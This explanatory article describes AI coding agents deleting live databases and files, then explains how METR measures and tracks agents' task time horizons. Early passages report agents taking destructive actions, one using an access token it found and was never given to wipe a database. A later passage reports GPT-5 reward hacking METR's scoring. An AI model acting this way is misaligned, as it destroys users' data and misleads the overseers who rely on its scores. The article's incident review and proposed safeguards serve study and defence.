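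Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old files, and Claude unpacked them without his noticing. The current state file now listed the real course platform. Claude then ran Terraform's `destroy` command, which removed the platform, the database and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

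Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that in April 2026 the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

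The database was hosted by Railway. According to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of secret key, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a delete command straight to Railway, which carried it out at once. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay for commands from programs.

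TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed this setup more than the model. Any script with the same token could have done the same damage, but most scripts don't search a computer for passwords and decide to use them.

More cases followed later in 2026. In July, Antipov reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, 2026). The same model deleted a user's entire home folder during a backup because it mistook the folder for a temporary copy (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

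TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder appear in a second place. A program that deletes everything under such a link can delete the original files.

In October, a Swedish television programme lost the finished edit of a season. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had also failed, so the makers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage.

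Nobody has counted how many similar jobs went well, so these reports don't give a rate. They do show which protections were missing.

| Case | What went wrong | What could have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | The agent could reach the live database during development | A separate development copy |
| DataTalks.Club | An old file made Terraform target the real platform | Reading the list of planned deletions, and a lock against deleting the database |
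| PocketOS | The agent found a token for the whole account | A token that worked only for the test system |
| Developer in July | The agent confused the live and test databases | Separate passwords for each |
| Home folder | The agent mistook the folder for a temporary copy | Access to only the folders the job needed |
| 48,000 files | A link led to files elsewhere | A trial run that listed the files' real locations |

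The safest way to start a data job is on a separate copy, so that a mistake damages only the copy. If the job has to change live data, a **dry run** comes first, in which the program lists everything it would change or delete without doing it. Terraform can produce such a list, and a person who read it before the `destroy` command ran would have seen the course database on it. For a large archive, the person can check the totals and a sample of the list. If the job was supposed to delete 200 duplicate photos but the list contains 48,000 files, something is wrong.

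The system has to enforce limits on access, because an agent can ignore or misunderstand a written instruction. An agent that only reads customer records should have a login that doesn't allow it to change them. Passwords and tokens for other systems should be stored where the agent can't find them. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token that nobody had given it for the job.

Backups need to be out of the agent's reach too. Grigorev now keeps some outside Terraform. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

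## How the length of task an agent can complete is measured

An agent's run time is a poor guide to what it can do, so METR measures a task's length by timing how long skilled people take to complete it. It gives agents the same tasks and uses the results to estimate each agent's 50% **time horizon**, the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

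### The tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 tasks of a single step, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.
- HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours.

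| Human time | Example |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster without changing what it does |

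Software scores every attempt, giving a pass or a fail on some tasks and a number on others. METR converts each number into a pass or a fail by comparing it with what people achieved. In RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

### Timing skilled people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. Because they had never seen the project before, METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

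Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called **baselines**, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. If several people succeeded, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer, according to METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

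### Running the agents

METR first uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose the model's harness, such as Claude Code, Codex or a simpler one. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times (eight in the original study), starting afresh each time, with a limit on time and tokens.

Software and people look through the runs for reward hacking, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs could finish in a day if nothing broke, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

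Each task now has a human completion time and a success rate, such as four out of six. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a large family could dominate the result. METR reduces this effect by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### The curve and its formula

Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The formula, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), can be written in two ways:

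*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The other two numbers, *h* and *β*, are specific to the model, and METR chooses the values that make the successes and failures it observed most probable.

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how steeply the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty.

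Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t<sub>p</sub>* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4, and the horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

### An example: Claude Mythos Preview

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026. Its reported horizons are 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve, because *h* is 17.4 hours and *β* follows from the ratio of the two horizons:

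*β* = ln 4 / ln(17.4 / 3.1) ≈ 0.80

For an eight-hour task, *t*/*h* is 0.46. Raising that to the power 0.80 gives about 0.54, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.54, or about 65%. For a 40-hour task, *t*/*h* is 2.30. Raising that to the same power gives about 1.95, so the predicted success rate is 1/2.95, or about 34%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.7.

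The figure for 40 hours is an extrapolation, because METR's set had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Even the 17.4-hour figure is doubtful, because METR published the Mythos result with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The tasks cover the range around 3.1 hours much better, but the 3.1-hour figure comes from the same curve and changes when the curve does.

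METR also publishes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon, calculated by **bootstrapping**. METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon from each draw. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results, so it shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set.

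METR's estimates have wide confidence intervals. In December 2025, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that the true value could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together.

### What the 50% refers to

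A model's chance of success can vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

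If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When one system attempted a task several times, all its results agreed in 83% of cases, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

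Trying again therefore often doesn't help. If the model can't do that kind of task, a sixth attempt will probably fail like the first five, whereas if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the six would succeed 98% of the time. A user can't tell from the horizon alone whether the model can do their kind of task.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so an agent with a 50% success rate on long tasks may be closer to human performance than it sounds. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds much faster growth by that measure. But Kwa notes that the testers often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task, which makes their success rate a weak standard.

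### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that the task contains. This is the earlier arithmetic of 1,000 dependent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Success halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

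*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

A model would therefore succeed 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon, and 12.5% of the time on tasks three times as long. With a horizon of 17.4 hours, Mythos Preview would have about a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% horizon would be 17.4 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or about 5.6 hours.

The reported 80% horizon is only 3.1 hours, so Mythos Preview does worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. If the curve holds beyond the horizon, it does better than predicted on longer tasks.

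In February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton's curve, a Weibull distribution, can be written as *p* = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>. This is Ord's original model when *k* is 1, and the failure rate falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a *k* of about 0.66.

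The following table compares the three curves for Mythos Preview.

| Length of task | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.66) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 17.4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 34% | 20% | 30% |

One possible reason for a falling failure rate is that an agent that gets through the start of a task has probably understood it. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the mistake behind a failed run usually comes early. But the curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not show when in a run the agent failed. A mix of tasks that suit the model and tasks that don't would produce the same shape, and the GPT-5 results suggest this is at least part of the explanation. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. The gap between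 3.1 and 5.6 hours is therefore good evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work.

For many purposes, the choice of curve makes little difference. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both a logistic curve and a curve that assumes a constant failure rate to the same mathematics problems. Both ranked the models alike and gave similar horizons. The paper uses the logistic curve as a convenient summary and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning fails.

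The choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be about 15 minutes with a constant failure rate, three and a half minutes with METR's logistic curve, and under two minutes with a falling failure rate. Hamilton's curve, fitted to METR's data, gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did. Ord considers these horizons deeply uncertain because both curves fitted the data about equally well.

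Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks. Kwa estimates about 300 very different tasks at each length, which agrees with the rule of three. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of scoring mistakes, no model could reach 99%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the shortage of long tasks

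By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 HCAST tasks and removing 15 tasks. It also corrected the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. Most of the corrections and removals involved confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

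The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval was still wide, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

The new set of tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes. METR also switched to new software for running its tests but found that this had only a small effect, so most of the difference came from the tasks and from chance.

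People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated. Long tasks are hard to time because METR needs skilled people who are free for days, and many of them will fail to finish the task. On average, half the attempts at tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful times for a 40-hour task would require six people to work for a week each. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that collecting the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years.

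Very long tasks are also hard to design. Each must be a single piece of work that nobody can easily split up, with instructions complete enough for a stranger and a result that software can score. People rarely work for a month under those conditions, without asking colleagues questions or getting feedback from a manager. But METR's set had no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person. Kwa therefore thinks a three-year horizon would have no single correct meaning. It could describe an agent that does a three-year project with regular feedback, or one that does it alone.

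In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but if their lengths are estimates, measurements at the top of that range still depend on judgment.

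### Whether human time measures difficulty

Models can fail at tasks that take a person ten seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, an example Ord gives, and can almost instantly finish some tasks that take people a long time. The horizon is useful only if such exceptions are rare enough that longer tasks are generally harder for models too.

Longer tasks were harder for models in the original set, where task length, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. The relationship is weaker elsewhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. Kwa doesn't know why. He also reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.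 A horizon therefore applies to a particular kind of work.

An agent's horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs and found outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor three hours might take a maintainer between 10 and 36 minutes. The agents' success rates matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times. This supports METR's comparison with a freelancer, but it means a company shouldn't judge an agent's horizon by how long its own experts would take.

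In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested in more detail how a task's difficulty relates to the time humans take to complete it, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and human time.

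The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task was not much harder for the systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check their method, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted those results from the rest. Their two models predicted better than the standard approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same results.

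They also calculated a general ability score for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore work better as a general score on this set of tasks than as literal lengths of time. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a simple check of METR's straight-line model would not reveal another flat stretch.

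### How far other choices move the result

The lack of long tasks makes the best models' horizons sensitive to details of the analysis. METR's software mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried reasonable alternatives in the analysis, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

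| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |

The second row shows that without its occasional failures on very easy tasks, Opus 4.6 has a better record but a shorter 50% horizon. A logistic curve can allow for those failures only by being flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Without them, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours. The 80% figures are therefore not an independent measurement. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the 80% figures are wrong by a factor of about ten.

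The correction in the third row matters because the task lengths are rough. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four. A task can end up among the longest because its estimate was too high, which tends to exaggerate the horizons of models that solve such tasks. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out either no effect or a 60% reduction.

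The drop in the last row came almost entirely from a few public RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. So a handful of tasks can shift the best model's measured time horizon by hours.

All these changes lower the 50% horizon, but counting failed human attempts would raise it. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take that person longer than six hours, so counting the attempt would increase the task's estimated length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because many people failed for unrelated reasons.

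When the same check included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A more serious possibility is that METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow. If the group's speed differed from the norm by as much as two people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

The doubling time, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, but they still double at the same rate. Kwa similarly argues that moderate errors in the original study's task lengths barely affected the trend, because those lengths differed by a factor of about 10,000.

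This argument fails if the errors change with the length of the task. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that missing human completion times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing more people on those tasks would do more to settle the question than fitting the curve differently.

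### Tidy tasks and cheating

Work that software can score is usually tidier than work in general. The instructions are complete, the goal doesn't change, and nobody else is editing the same files. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Even the messiest tasks were tidy enough for software to score, so this is only modest evidence that models are improving as quickly at ordinary jobs.

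METR replies to doubts about its tasks partly by pointing to other benchmarks, where it found similar exponential growth but different time horizons. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmarks, including METR's, share too many sources of error to confirm one another. Many of the others also use estimated human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily to do well on all of them.

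Kwa concedes part of this. AI companies can train models on any kind of task that software can score, so models may be better at such tasks than at similar work without automatic scoring. METR also tends to build tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could favour tasks where progress is about to happen. In its November 2026 update, METR tries to go beyond tasks that are scored automatically. In one task, models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judge the designs.

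Reward hacking can make a measured time horizon too long, because a run that tricks the scoring software looks like a success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning in METR's tests found many cases of cheating. Reviewers can correct the scores of runs they catch, but undetected cheating still counts in the model's favour. Counting every caught cheat as a failure could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

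## How fast that length has grown since 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a 50% time horizon of about five minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of about 17 hours, roughly 200 times as long.

METR has used three sets of tasks over this period: the original 170 tasks, the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and a set with much longer tasks introduced in November 2026. The same model gets a different time horizon on each set, so the table lists results from the first two separately. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

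| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min (4 to 18 min) | 5 min (3 to 10 min) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 min (original tasks) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 min (original tasks) |
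| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | About 1 h (Time Horizon 1.1) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 17.4 h (above the reliable range) | 3.1 h (Time Horizon 1.1) |

The 50% figures for the first four models come from METR's January 2026 release, and the 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The January figures predate METR's March correction, so those for recent models are probably a little high. The correction lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

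Successive models are hard to rank; the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, overlap. But this uncertainty is far too small to account for the growth from minutes to hours.

Few precise figures exist for newer models. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity and had published no horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 by August. For the November tasks, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is more than twice the figure for Mythos Preview, but the two figures do not give a growth rate because the tasks are different and most of their human times are estimates.

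Claude Mythos 5.2 is probably stronger still. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) calls it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave no time horizon for the model.

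### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR sees no reason yet to use an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

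If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> in a year. The table shows this yearly factor for METR's main estimates.

| Published | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
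| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161), or 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Includes recent models | Set with much longer tasks | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10 times (5.5 to 52) |

If a model can do one-hour tasks, its successor a year later can do tasks of a little over three hours at the oldest growth rate, or ten hours at the newest.

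METR got a long-run doubling time of 196 days when it combined its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for later models, the same as it got with the original tasks alone. METR rounds this to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Newsroom America confuses the long-run trend with the more recent one when it gives four months as the finding of the original chart.

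The faster estimates come from leaving out the early models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. When Kwa and colleagues first suggested that growth had sped up in 2024, they had only about six models as evidence. By January 2026 there were enough models that *METR Time Horizons* treated the speed-up as confirmed and described growth as about tenfold a year.

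The November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues puts the doubling time between 2.1 and 4.9 months. That interval includes both of January's Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, 4.3 months and 89 days (2.9 months), so it is not clear evidence of a further speed-up. But it excludes both six and a half and seven months, so the best models are improving faster on this measure than they did before 2024.

### Whether the tasks create the speed-up

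The choice of tasks explains part of the change. Measured from the same starting year, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with Time Horizon 1.1 than with the original tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it had no strict rule for selecting them.

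But the speed-up also appears on the original tasks, where the doubling time falls from 196 days for the whole period to 109 days for models since 2024. The starting year therefore affects the estimate more than the set of tasks does. *METR Time Horizons* also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's choice of tasks can't explain that change, although AI companies may have concentrated on the kinds of skill that benchmarks measure.

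Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that a 30-minute task is not much harder for models than a 2-minute one, so a horizon can rise quickly through this range with little real improvement. Horizons passed through it in 2024. On Time Horizon 1.1, they rose from five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling every two and a half months.

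Growth above that range has been a little slower. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the horizon rose from one hour to 17.4 hours in about 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. This estimate and the previous one are rough, since each uses only two models, and this one ends above the range METR considers reliable. They suggest the flat stretch exaggerated the growth of 2024, but it can't account for the growth that followed.

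### Better harnesses

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, more than from the models inside them, and that METR doesn't test these products. If so, these harnesses may explain why agents became more useful, but they can't explain the growth in METR's time horizons, which would then understate what programmers gained. By August 2026, METR listed both products among the harnesses it could choose for an evaluation, so they may have contributed to later results.

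METR's switch to new testing software allows a more direct check, because the agent set-ups changed too. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software.

| Model | Old software | New software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

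The largest changes were a rise and a fall of about a third, and chance explains some of them. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old set-up. But when METR repeated the comparison on the newer tasks with three of the models, the two set-ups gave horizons within a few minutes of each other. These effects are tiny compared with the growth from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. A harness built for runs of several days, like those described earlier, could matter more on very long tasks, but METR's comparison did not include one.

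### Reinforcement learning and computation per task

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. It works best when software can score the attempts, as with code that has tests. AI companies greatly expanded this kind of training from 2024, and the resulting models learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more computation per task.

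Both the timing and the pattern of gains fit reinforcement learning as the cause. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. The November update found that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. Better general abilities or more thinking time should have helped with both, so the gap is some evidence that training on verifiable tasks drove the gains. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies have also put more effort of every kind into coding.

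More reinforcement learning did not bring sudden jumps either. Greenblatt had thought it could plausibly lead to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt noted that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large leaps, despite much bigger training runs.

Toby Ord, whose constant failure rate the previous section described, considers computation per task the main cause of recent gains, but Greenblatt has disputed this. METR's horizons can't resolve the dispute. METR checks that each model had enough tokens for its tasks, so a newer model may get a longer horizon partly because it can make good use of more computation. Running old and new models with the same computation per task would show how much of the gain comes from extra computation. The nearest evidence, the *MirrorCode* costs given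 earlier, is mixed, because GPT-5.5 cost more than GPT-5 but Opus 4.7 cost less than Opus 4.1. If some newer models do more at lower cost, rising spending per task can't explain all of the gains.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is the best-supported explanation for the speed-up that began in 2024. Nobody has measured how much of its effect comes from better decisions and how much from longer reasoning.

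### AI that speeds up AI research

Another, newer possible cause is the use of AI models to do part of the research that produces the next models, since each generation can then speed up work on the next. METR examined this at Anthropic and published its assessment in November 2026. Anthropic's scores on its own benchmark index, AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

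METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%, but cited no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had METR remove some of the evidence from the published report.

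Time horizons don't yet show a twofold speedup. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons on Time Horizon 1.1 were doubling about every three months. Twice that speed would mean a doubling every month and a half, which is outside the interval in the November update. The difference could arise because the update covers more companies than Anthropic, because its trend may average over a longer period, or because a horizon need not rise in step with a benchmark index. Research by AI may well be speeding up progress inside Anthropic, but it isn't needed to explain the time-horizon trend, which was already fast in 2024.

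Training methods can also cause a temporary burst. In 2026, OpenAI's base models began improving much faster at predicting text, the skill that the first stage of training teaches. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a possible explanation to rule out first, without claiming to know that it's true. OpenAI may have failed to make that stage larger for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. This would raise capabilities quickly, but the faster pace wouldn't necessarily last.

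### How earlier forecasts turned out

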